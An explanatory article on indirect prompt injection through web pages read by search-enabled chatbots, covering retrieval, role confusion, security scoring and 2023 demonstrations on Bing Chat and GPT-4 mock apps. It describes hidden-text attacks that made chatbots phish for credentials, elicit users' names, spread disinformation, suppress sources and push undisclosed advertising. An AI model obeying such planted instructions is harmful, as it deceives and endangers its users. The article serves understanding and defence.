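# How Web Pages Inject Instructions into Search-Enabled Chatbots, from GPT-4 Plugins to Consumer Search

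## How a search-enabled chatbot turns web pages into an answer

A search-enabled chatbot uses a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time) to answer questions, and can search the web or open pages for information. Microsoft's Bing Chat brought this design to a wide audience in early 2023, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others now offer it. Text from web pages goes into the same input as the user's question, so anyone who writes a page can include instructions meant for the chatbot, and the chatbot may follow them. This is a form of prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow instructions that neither its developer nor its user gave.

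### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user discussing a particular compact camera with a chatbot asks, "is this camera worth buying?" The model may have no information about this month's price or the latest reviews, because its training ended some time ago. *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes the search process as a loop. The model determines from the prompt whether to search, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and these steps may repeat several times before the model writes an answer with cited sources. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more.

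According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might begin with a general query about CCR8 drug development, then search for a conference report about one drug candidate. For the camera, the first query might be its name plus "review", and the next might concern complaints about its autofocus. ChatGPT may also draw on the user's approximate location and on facts it has saved about the user from earlier conversations. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different pages, and an author who wants a page to turn up has to anticipate the queries ChatGPT writes.

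These queries go to a search index, a catalogue of pages that software has collected in advance. Much of this is ordinary web search. Fortune (2024), citing an OpenAI vice president, reported that Bing was one of the engines behind ChatGPT's search. It also reported that OpenAI had not named the others. OpenAI also has its own crawler, and site owners must allow it to access their site to be eligible for ChatGPT's results. Eligibility does not guarantee placement, and OpenAI discloses little about how it ranks results except that it uses several factors.

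One common way of ranking can be stated exactly. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, describe systems in which an embedding model converts the query q and every document D into lists of numbers, E(q) and E(D). Texts on similar matters get lists that point in similar directions. The system scores each document by the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖)

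The score runs from −1 to 1, and the system keeps the K documents that score highest. Chang and colleagues mostly use K = 5. A web search engine also ranks pages on other factors, such as links, freshness and the publisher's reputation, but it too has a cut-off, and pages below it don't affect the answer.

How much of a chosen page the model receives varies. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the model can run a search, open a page, or look for something within a page. Developers can also set how much result text reaches the model. Anthropic's basic search puts every result into the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes an answer, including the developer's instructions and the conversation. In newer versions, the model first writes a small program that filters the results for relevance. Anthropic says this saves tokens, the words and word fragments that models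 process, but does not claim that it defends against injected instructions.

A separate tool retrieves whole pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. If a chatbot fetched five camera reviews of that length to answer a question of fewer than ten tokens, its input would include about 12,500 tokens written by strangers.

The model then writes its verdict on the camera and attaches links. OpenAI's citations show only the most relevant references, and the complete list of addresses the model consulted is often longer. A page can therefore be in the context while the model writes, even though the user gets no link to it. In Anthropic's system, search results count as input again in later turns, so the text of a review page is still in the context when the user goes on to ask about a tripod.

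### Three routes into the context

A page has to compete with other pages only when the chatbot finds it through search. The person buying the camera has never heard of the page, so the page's author needs it to outrank the others for whatever queries the model writes.

When a user pastes a link and asks what the review there concludes, the chatbot fetches that page whatever its search rank. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, including those in earlier search results and fetched pages, so one page can still lead the model to another. The restriction is meant to make it harder for an attacker to steal a user's data by getting the model to open an invented address that contains it.

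An assistant built into the browser doesn't need a web address, because it reads the page the user has open. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named indirect prompt injection, described this route for the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. With a sidebar or a pasted link, the page's text reaches the model almost automatically. The attacker needs to attract visitors to the page, which people have long done with advertisements and forum posts.

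### Instructions and data in one stream

However the page's text is retrieved, it joins the rest of the model's input. In harmony, OpenAI's format for conversations, web pages arrive as tool output. The software combines this output with the other messages into a single list of tokens. Markers in the list show where each message begins and whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool.

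The markers are supposed to indicate how much authority each piece of text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the developer's text outranks the user's, and that the model should treat tool output as information for its answer, never as instructions. OpenAI's version, the Chain of Command, assigns each instruction a level of authority, which the model is supposed to use to settle conflicts between instructions.

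But a marker is just a few more tokens in the list, which the model has learned in training to follow. No separate mechanism stops the model from acting on a sentence in the wrong part of the list. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's entry to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, only the next token to predict from all the text so far. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate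 whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it.

Many developers label retrieved text as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues examined how role labels affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers on that activity, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. When run on injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated, whatever its marker. For example, they classified a passage in tool output as the user's if it was phrased like a user's request. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70%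 where it was strongest. Those percentages do not carry over to camera advice, but the same confusion would be just as useful to someone who only wanted to slant a review.

Models refuse many injected instructions, and Ye and colleagues separate two reasons that look the same from outside. A model may recognise that the text came from a web page and treat it only as information, which would protect it however the instruction is worded. Or it may recognise the text as a kind of attack it saw in training, which helps little when the wording is new. The researchers think current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks.

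### Why hidden text survives

Hidden text is text on a web page that software can read but a human visitor does not see. A page can contain hidden text because its file holds both words and rules for how the browser displays them. An author can make a sentence the same colour as its background, set it in type too small to read, or put it in a part of the file that browsers do not display.

Software that prepares a page for a language model typically keeps the words and discards most of the display rules, since colours and positions use up tokens and don't help the model assess a camera. If those rules were hiding a sentence, removing them leaves it looking like the rest of the text. The software cannot simply drop everything a visitor would not see, because legitimate pages also contain a lot of hidden text, such as folded menus, image descriptions for blind readers, and answers that open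 at a click.

Greshake and colleagues observed that in the Edge sidebar, instructions on a page that were invisible to the user still reached the model and affected it. Evidence on how individual products extract text is thinner. For *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a tester who goes by rhyannonjoy had Claude fetch pages and describe what it received. Claude reported no styling code in any test, but a model's account of its own input is not reliable. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the same tester found that styling code used up the entire allowance for page content, so extraction evidently differs even between products from the same company.

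A person may also see text on a page that the model never receives. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, does not support sites that build their pages with JavaScript in the visitor's browser. An injected instruction need not be hidden, because the model receives visible text too. Hiding it only keeps human readers and the site's owner from noticing.

### Retrieval injection and its neighbours

Retrieval injection is prompt injection through content that the assistant itself fetches. It is the web form of indirect prompt injection, a broader research term that also covers emails and shared documents. A planted page is a web page, or part of one, that someone has written to influence an assistant that reads it. Suppose a review of the camera contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend the camera and leave out its faults. If the chatbot fetches the review and follows the instruction,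 this is retrieval injection. If the user unknowingly copies the line from the review into the chat, it is still prompt injection, but not retrieval injection, because the assistant didn't fetch the text. Greshake and colleagues list that case separately, as an injection that the user delivers.

Retrieval injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its own rules. In retrieval injection, the user asks an innocent question and the attack harms them.

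Training-data poisoning happens earlier than retrieval injection. The attacker gets text into the material a developer uses to build a model, which alters the model itself. Retrieval injection leaves the model unchanged and acts only while the planted text is in the context. If the author removes the line from the camera review, later readers of the page are safe once any old cached copies are gone. Greshake and colleagues point out that retrieval injection also takes less technical skill than earlier attacks that plant a backdoor in a language model, and requires almost no knowledge of the model or control over it.

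Search-engine optimisation, or making a page rank higher, is mostly a legitimate trade and contains no instruction to a model, but it can help an attacker get a malicious page in front of one. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) mention repeated query terms, manipulated titles and copied passages as ways to promote a page. They note that once search results become a model's input, promotion determines which untrusted instructions the model receives.

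A page can also mislead a chatbot with false information alone. If a review overstates the camera's battery life, a chatbot may repeat the figure without having followed any instruction. The harm to the buyer may be the same as from an injection, but a defence that looks for instructions will find none on the page. The distinction between false content and injection is not always clear. A page that calls the camera the best on the market is advertising, and one that orders assistants to call it the best is an injection, but many sentences fall somewhere between the two.

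### Exposure and compliance

For retrieval injection to succeed, two things have to happen. The search must retrieve the planted page and its text must enter the model's context, which is exposure. Then the model must do what the planted text asks, which is compliance. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(compliance | exposure)

In a hypothetical case, if a planted camera review reaches the context in one conversation out of ten and the model complies in half of those, the attack works 5% of the time. A test that starts with the review already in the context would measure a 50% success rate.

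Chang and colleagues criticize most earlier evaluations for assuming that the hostile text was already in the model's context. In one set-up, the attacker's message was the latest email and the user asked the model to respond to the latest email. In another, the collection to be searched held a single malicious text. Such tests are a reasonable way to measure compliance, but their results should not be read as the risk to an ordinary user asking an ordinary question. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks that start after the hostile content has been delivered. They measure exposure separately, as the share of cases in which the planted page is among the first k pages admitted to the context, and record a hijack only when the model observably carries out the injected task.

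Tests on live products have the opposite problem, because the experimenter often sees only the final answer. If the chatbot describes the camera soberly, it may never have retrieved the planted review, or it may have read the review and ignored the instruction. If it recommends the camera warmly, it might have done so anyway, and the experimenter can tell only by comparing the answer with ones written without the planted text. Exposure and compliance are also separate from the number of public web pages that carry such instructions, which researchers can learn only by surveying the web.

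## Why the attacker needs no login, account or access to the chatbot

To read someone's email, an intruder ordinarily has to get into the account, and that takes credentials: a password, a key, a logged-in session, or whatever else proves a right of access. Retrieval injection takes no credentials for the chatbot it targets. Zhou and colleagues observe that publishers can embed instructions "without authority over the application". Set out as premises, the argument is short:

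1. Anyone may publish text on the web.
2. A search-enabled chatbot fetches public text on its user's behalf.
3. The model cannot reliably tell instructions in that text from the instructions of its developer and user.
4. Therefore someone who publishes a page can sometimes direct the chatbot while it works for another person, without ever entering that person's session.

Anyone can publish a web page, and search-enabled chatbots are built to read web pages. The person who publishes a page doesn't need to register with the chatbot's maker or ask its permission. Site owners who want to appear in ChatGPT's results instead have to give OpenAI's crawler access to their sites.

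The argument depends most on the third premise, where the word "reliably" matters because the conclusion requires only occasional mistakes. The argument would still hold if a model ignored 99 of every 100 planted instructions, although the attack would be much less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trace the mistakes to putting developers' instructions and other people's text into a single context.

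When a Firefox user asked for a summary, the browser built a prompt from the page's title, the selected content and some instructions, then sent it to the user's chosen chatbot, such as Claude or Gemini, according to CyberInsider. In October 2025, Florian Port of the German security firm ERNW found that an attacker could inject instructions through the title. Whoever runs a page writes its title, and needs no account with Mozilla, Anthropic or Google to do so. Mozilla has since added mitigations, though the researchers say the underlying problem extends beyond Firefox.

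### What the attacker can do without, and what the attack still takes

The attacker who planted the camera review doesn't need the password to the buyer's chatbot account, an API key (the code that lets a program use a model in a customer's name), or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). An injected instruction is ordinary prose, and it may not have to be detailed. Based on their observations of 2023 systems, Greshake and colleagues thought an attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out how to persuade the user or which follow-up searches to run.

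The author also doesn't need any contact with the buyer, at least when the chatbot finds the review through search. This is less true when the buyer pastes a link or uses a browser assistant, because somebody must first bring the buyer to the page.

The attacker still needs a place to publish, a page that the search retrieves (which can be difficult to arrange), and a user who asks a matching question. An instruction hidden in a camera review has no effect if users ask only about washing machines. The model must also follow the instruction after the search retrieves the page.

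The author may need a login to publish the review, for example on a photographers' forum that accepts posts only from members. But the forum password gives no access to anything at OpenAI or Google, and the chatbot would read the same words just as readily on the author's own site. Forum posts and comments are also a small part of what researchers have found. Khodayari and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the injections in their web crawl to site operators and under 2% to user comments.

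An attacker can still use a chatbot account for practice. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to need to refine their attacks, and advises organisations to log failed tool calls, which might reveal an early attempt. But an attacker can open an account with a consumer chatbot and rehearse there. Those failures would appear in the provider's logs, if anywhere, so a company whose staff later ask a question that leads the chatbot to the attacker's page would not see them.

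### SQL injection: the same confusion, without the cure

Prompt injection, like SQL injection, can be carried out without a login. A public form field on a badly built website can let a stranger extract or alter the whole database behind it. Both attacks work because a system treats text supplied as data as though it were an instruction.

In the usual SQL injection attack, the attacker has to interact with the target directly by typing into its form. The camera reviewer writes on an unrelated site and waits for the chatbot to retrieve the page.

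David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison leads developers to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and he argues that none exists. The lasting fixes for injection attacks enforce a separation that the underlying machine already makes. A database handles commands differently from stored values, and some processors can tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data for a fix to enforce. Training a model to give priority to instructions, marking retrieved text as data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Scanning for known bad phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly.

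This is a good reason to think that nobody can guarantee the separation inside the model, but experiments are needed to show how often a well-trained model will get it wrong. David C concludes cautiously that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. His practical advice still applies even if models improve a great deal. Developers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

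He also fears that companies are repeating a mistake made with SQL injection by building language models into most applications and leaving the precautions until later. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had dealt with the problem. It took a decade of compromises and data leaks to produce better defaults.

### Stored cross-site scripting: a closer match

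In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker puts code in content that a website stores, such as a comment. The site later serves the comment to other visitors, whose browsers run the code as if the site had written it. If a visitor is logged in, the code may be able to act in that visitor's session. The attacker does not need the visitor's password or have to be online when the code runs.

Stored cross-site scripting resembles retrieval injection more closely than SQL injection does. In both attacks, the hostile text sits in a public place until a victim's software collects it, and then it takes effect with permissions its author never had. A forum account lets the attacker post the text but gives no access to the victim.

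Injecting instructions differs from injecting code in which system has the flaw. A forum that lets visitors' code run is itself flawed, and it can fix this by converting the special characters in each comment so that browsers display the code as text instead of running it. Even a perfect fix won't block an English sentence addressed to AI assistants, because the forum is meant to display English sentences. That weakness is in the chatbot, a separate product that the forum's owner does not control. The owner can delete the post on noticing it, but cannot convert its characters in a way that keeps it readable to people and stops chatbots from following it.

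A browser that accepts the code will run it for one visitor after another, but a model may follow a planted instruction for one user and ignore it for the next.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a system that misuses its own authority for somebody else a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file where the compiler would put debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler also kept the system's billing file, which ordinary users had no permission to change. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing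 records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and it applied the system's authority to a request from the user, without anyone stealing a password. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault as a product passing on a request without sufficiently preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source. A chatbot connected to a mailbox fits this description. If a planted page gets it to send a message, the mail service receives a request from the user's assistant, with the user's permission and nothing to show that a stranger started it.

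Hardy concluded from the episode that operating systems needed capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Users would then have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and since they had none for the billing file, the trick would fail. David C thinks engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". The compiler received the file name as a separate item, so a programmer could record who had supplied it. A chatbot's model blends the user's question and five web pages into one answer, and nobody can tell from a sentence in that answer whose text caused it.

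The attack differs from Hardy's case in two other ways. Hardy's user was a customer with the right to run the compiler, while someone who writes a web page has no standing with the chatbot. A chatbot that only searches also has very little authority to misuse. When an attacker gets it to recommend the wrong camera, the attacker exploits the buyer's trust in the chatbot, and the chatbot doesn't exceed anyone's permissions.

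### How a vulnerability score records the missing login

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 of the specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), includes a metric called Privileges Required, which records the access an attacker must have before the attack. Its value is None when the attacker has not logged in and needs no access to the vulnerable system's settings or files, and None gives the highest score. FIRST adds that an account anyone can open for themselves generally does not count as a privilege, so the forum membership and a free chatbot account for rehearsing the attack would probably not change the value.

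User Interaction is a separate metric. It records what a person other than the attacker has to do. In version 4.0, Passive means limited, involuntary contact with the attacker's material, and FIRST puts most stored cross-site scripting there. Active means a specific, conscious step, such as submitting a particular string or dismissing a security warning. The examples do not include a chatbot, so an analyst has to reason from the nearest case. A plausible reading of the camera attack looks like this:

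| Metric | What it records | The planted camera review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network: anywhere on the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get past built-in protections | Low, or High if the product has a filter to evade |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not fully control | Present: the page must turn up for the buyer's question |
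| Privileges Required | Access the attacker must already hold | None |
| User Interaction | What another person must do | Passive: the buyer asks an ordinary question |

The last value is debatable if the buyer pastes in a link to the review, because pasting is a conscious step that involves the attacker's page. None of these values is a probability. FIRST states that Attack Complexity does not measure how many attempts an attack takes, so a planted page that works in one conversation out of twenty could get the same base score as one that works every time.

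EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft published in June 2025, is an example of such scoring, although the hostile text came by email and not from a web page. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists Microsoft's score of 9.3, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score of 7.5. Under both scores, the attacker needed no privileges. The scores differ because only Microsoft's includes effects beyond the vulnerable system and some loss of integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data.

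Both also set User Interaction to None, which is a little surprising because the email did nothing until someone asked Copilot a question. The scores use CVSS 3.1, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains that versions before 4.0 offered only None or Required. An assessor had to either ignore the routine question or group it with actions like switching off a security feature. Version 4.0's Passive option would seem to fit better. "No user interaction" in older records therefore does not always mean that the user did nothing.

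### The harm depends on what the assistant may do

An attacker who needs no credentials is still limited by what the chatbot can do. For systems with tools, David C puts the worst case at whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A chatbot that can only search and write can mislead a buyer by praising the camera, hiding its faults, or sending the buyer to a fraudulent shop. Greshake and colleagues add that it can ask the user for personal details, and that ChatGPT could write a link whose text concealed the real address. If the chatbot had access to a mailbox, the same planted sentence might get it to read private messages and forward them.

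Limiting a chatbot to web search does not remove the risk. The conversation may contain private facts, and an assistant that can open web addresses might leak them through the addresses it opens. Anthropic restricted its fetch tool because of this risk. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection could also make an assistant copy it into its stored notes, so that it came back in later sessions after the page had gone.

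David C recommends using ordinary software controls to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping hostile text out. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a stranger's camera review, an assistant would have no access to the user's mailbox, because the stranger has none. The rule is attractively simple, but it would stop the assistant from comparing reviews and then emailing the result to a relative, which the user might well want. It also doesn't protect the answer itself, since the chatbot must still be able to write about the camera and needs no privileges to recommend it.

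Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its severity classification for AI systems. It rates prompt injection Critical if an attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction. It assesses content issues separately, under its responsible-AI principles. A slanted camera recommendation would probably count as a content issue, so the number of published vulnerabilities would be a poor measure of how often chatbots mislead shoppers.

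### Dishonest websites never needed credentials either

A sceptic could accept all of this and ask what is new. People have posted fake reviews for as long as the web has had reviews, without needing a password to the reader's computer. If a search-only chatbot can do no more than repeat a bad recommendation, "no credentials required" may only mean that anyone can publish lies on the web.

Greshake and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023 and granted that users may come across untrustworthy sources anyway. But they argued that language models write in an authoritative tone and that people rely too heavily on their impartiality, especially when the answer is hard to check, as with a long document or one in a foreign language. That is a fair point, but it isn't specific to injection, since a chatbot would repeat an inflated battery figure in the same confident tone.

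An instruction in the chatbot's context can change how the model uses every other source there, whereas a dishonest review in an ordinary list of search results cannot alter the other entries. Greshake and colleagues found that an injected model might search for further evidence to support the planted claim, summarise the results wrongly, or show only some of its sources. They also demonstrated on Bing Chat that an injection could block a chosen source. Khodayari and colleagues found a template on 540 pages of a single site that declares its page the authority on a topic, tells models to trust no other source and asks for prominent citation. This is evidence that the site's publisher intended to influence models, but it gives little indication of how common the tactic is or whether models follow such instructions.

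The reader also loses the usual grounds for suspicion. Someone who visits the fake review sees its address, advertisements and breathless prose. In the chatbot's answer, the same claim appears in the assistant's own words, perhaps without a link to the source. In 2026, the security company Permiso reported that an attacker could add a short passage to a web page so that, when a user asked ChatGPT for a summary, links from that page appeared as live links in ChatGPT's interface. The Hacker News (2026) described the injection itself as less noteworthy than the way its result reached the user, as part of the summary. A reader who trusts ChatGPT is less likely to suspect a phishing link there than on an unfamiliar site.

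If no other page the chatbot retrieves mentions a camera's battery, a false figure on one page may do as much harm as an injected instruction, and planting it takes no more access. Injection gives an attacker the most extra power when the chatbot has also retrieved honest sources that would otherwise have corrected the answer.

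## The first demonstrations in 2023: Bing Chat and GPT-4 with plugins

Greshake and colleagues described what planted text might do and tested it on chat applications they had built themselves and on Bing Chat as Microsoft supplied it. They first posted their paper in February 2023, within weeks of Bing Chat's launch, and revised it that May. Newer models and products have since replaced all the systems they tested, so the results describe how chatbots behaved in 2023.

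### Mock applications with search, page view and memory

Greshake and colleagues designed their mock applications before Bing Chat or ChatGPT plugins existed, as a guess at what such products would look like. Each was a chat program that used an OpenAI model (GPT-4 in the later tests) and a selection of tools. The model could search, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look up contacts, and keep notes in a simple memory. None of these tools reached the real internet, and searches returned results that the researchers had prepared. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that others could reproduce the runs.

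In one test, a user asked where Albert Einstein was born. The search tool returned a Wikipedia article with an instruction in the middle, hidden in a comment that visitors to the page would not see. The model followed the instruction and searched for a meaningless keyword. That search returned a second planted text, and the model then gave Einstein's birthplace correctly, but in the voice of a pirate, a harmless sign that the injection had worked. Splitting the attack in two allowed the text hidden in the article to be very short. The second text could be as long and conspicuous as the attacker liked, because the user would never look at it.

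The memory test began with a model that had already accepted a planted instruction. The model saved the instruction in its notes on the conversation, and the researchers then deleted the session and started another. In the new session, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, and then it resumed the pirate voice. The attack depended on the user's request, but the request would be unnecessary in a product that loads its memories automatically. Researchers later reported memory attacks on real products.

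The GPT-4 application's opening instructions included a warning to avoid prompt injections, but the attacks still worked, so a warning alone was evidently a weak defence. However, the software passed retrieved text to the model as a system message, the role that normally carries the developer's own instructions. The mock applications may therefore have been easier to attack than a product that labels web pages as tool output.

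### Bing Chat and the Edge sidebar

Bing Chat was a real product that ran on a version of GPT-4 Microsoft had adapted for search. Microsoft had not fully published how it worked, so the researchers could judge it only by its answers. They put instructions in the comments of HTML files on their own computers, opened the files in the Edge browser, and talked to Bing Chat in the sidebar. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when the conversation began.

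Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues found that similar text worked when it came from a web page, and inferred that Microsoft filtered what users typed and what the chatbot wrote, but not the web pages it read. Attacks often worked in all three of Bing Chat's modes, "creative", "balanced" and "precise". The chatbot usually kept following the planted text for the rest of the conversation.

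In several tests, hidden text made the chatbot act against its user. In one session, the researchers posed as a journalist and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work, and whether the user wrote under a real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, whose address contained the name. The hidden text had described the goal and the form of the link in some detail, but Bing Chat added the small talk and the exclusive community itself.

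For the phishing test, the hidden text asked Bing Chat to persuade the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to log in at a given address to claim it. Bing Chat added, without being asked, that the offer would expire soon. In a related test of links to malicious software, Bing Chat presented the link as an urgent security update for Edge. In a less conspicuous version, it placed the attacker's link after two genuine search results, as further reading. The researchers thought this version arguably more dangerous because it looked like an ordinary answer.

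MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes another test Greshake ran, on a website he had made. Bing Chat posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the visitor's credit card details. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's work on AI security, told the magazine that there was "no silver bullet at this point".

### Changing the answer itself

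Other tests interfered with the searching and summarising that the user had asked Bing Chat to do. These tests are the closest to the planted camera review, since the attacker only needs the chatbot to give a slanted answer.

To make Bing Chat give wrong summaries, Greshake and colleagues adapted a jailbreak that casts the model as a deceitful character. Bing Chat then made claims that contradicted the pages it cited or had nothing to do with them. The researchers had not chosen these false claims in advance. In their disinformation test, they aimed to make Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. It did so, and misrepresented an article it cited in support. A Bing Chat session without the hidden text summarised the same article correctly, which makes this one of the few tests with a comparison. The cause is still a little uncertain because the chatbot's earlier false answers remained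 in the context, and the researchers could not tell whether these had helped to mislead it.

In the source-blocking test, the researchers used hidden text to tell Bing Chat to discard anything from *The New York Times*. When they asked for a summary of American headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper directly, Bing Chat called it a source of misinformation and searched for evidence. In one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which has no bearing on the accuracy of its reporting.

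Biasing Bing Chat's answers took even less instruction. The researchers described an imaginary user, either a liberal from San Francisco or a conservative from Texas, and asked the chatbot to agree with that person's views, without mentioning any political topic. When they asked how Donald Trump had handled COVID-19, the liberal version called his response chaotic and misleading, and the conservative version called it courageous. Both answers cited established news organisations, so a reader who glanced at the links would have had no reason to distrust either.

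In the test of undisclosed advertising, hidden text instructed Bing Chat to favour Fujifilm over other camera brands, to appear unbiased, and to display search results that made the same recommendation. The paper includes screenshots of the outcome, but none of Bing Chat answering the same question without the hidden text. Bing Chat might well have recommended a Fujifilm camera anyway, so the screenshots cannot show how far the injection changed its advice.

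Another group of attacks made Bing Chat less useful. One had it replace the letters in its search queries with lookalike characters from other alphabets, so the queries looked normal on screen but returned useless results. Bing Chat then sometimes made up an answer from the original question and cited one of the irrelevant pages.

### What these tests left open

Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates and left measuring them to later work. Because chat sessions develop differently each time, they thought a proper measurement would need many repetitions, with varied wording and topics. It would also have to cover how often a user's question triggered the planted text and how convincing the chatbot remained across follow-up questions.

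They report that the hidden texts often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little care they had taken. This suggests that Bing Chat was easy to steer, but it is the impression of people who were choosing examples for a paper. Other attempts failed because Bing Chat complied but lied so obviously, or pushed a link so crudely, that few users would have believed it. They did not test any of the answers on users.

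The researchers placed no injections where a public search could find them, because they did not want to affect strangers. The sidebar tests therefore show that the chatbot would follow injected instructions once it read them, but not that a search would lead it to them. The researchers believed the attacks would also work through search, and pointed to reports of people who had put instructions on their personal pages.

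Their tests of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, indicate that an attack that works in a demonstration may work less well in ordinary use. Instructions in a second open file could alter Copilot's suggestions, but were much less effective inside larger programs. A planted web page may also be less effective when it shares the context with a lot of other text, although the researchers did not test this.

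The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, and called it a grey area whether the attack counted as a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could change a model's behaviour.

### Hidden notes on professors' home pages

In early 2023, academics put instructions for chatbots on their own public web pages, a step Greshake and colleagues had avoided. Mark Riedl, a computer science professor, added a line in white text on a white background to his academic profile, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison (2023) reported in *Prompt injection* that Bing then described Riedl that way when it answered questions about him.

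Bing collected Riedl's page, retrieved it for a question about him, and passed the invisible line to the model without anyone opening the page in a browser. The result shows both that the instruction reached the model and that the model followed it, since Bing was unlikely to have made up such an absurd claim by chance. A note asking Bing to call him a leading expert on AI would have been much weaker evidence, because Bing might have said that anyway.

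However, Riedl could easily get his page retrieved, because a professor's own profile is the obvious source for a question about that professor and, unlike a camera review, has few rivals. By the following year, Bing had stopped calling Riedl a time travel expert. It is unclear whether Microsoft blocked the attack or a change to the model or the index happened to remove it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, hid a similar note in his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output, and MIT Technology Review reports that this worked. The magazine also quotes a chatbot-written biography saying that he has regrettably won no awards for his work with cows. This is less clear evidence, because he got it while "playing around with GPT-4". He may have meant Bing, which ran on GPT-4, but GPT-4 without a search tool could not have read the page when he asked.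 A July 2024 copy of his Princeton biography still contains the note, now addressed to chatbots in general.

Cristiano Giardina's public website *Bring Sydney Back* used hidden instructions to revive "Sydney", an erratic persona of Microsoft's chatbot that the company had shut down. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* describes conversations with this persona inside Edge. Unlike Riedl's profile, the site did not depend on search, because visitors gave the chatbot the page through the sidebar.

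### What OpenAI foresaw about plugins

Meanwhile, ChatGPT was also gaining ways to read the web. OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, introduced outside services that the model could call during a conversation. Expedia's plugin searched for travel, Zapier's connected to other applications, and OpenAI supplied its own web browser.

Each developer wrote a description of their plugin for the model to read. When a user enabled plugins, ChatGPT put their documentation into the context, and the model selected which ones to call based on the conversation. Developers could word a description so that the model would call their plugin instead of a competitor's, and later experiments tested this tactic.

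OpenAI's plugin announcement mentions prompt injection once. Its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could "perform sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails, and get around safety restrictions. This warning is about the plugins themselves and does not cover a legitimate plugin that fetches a page written by someone else.

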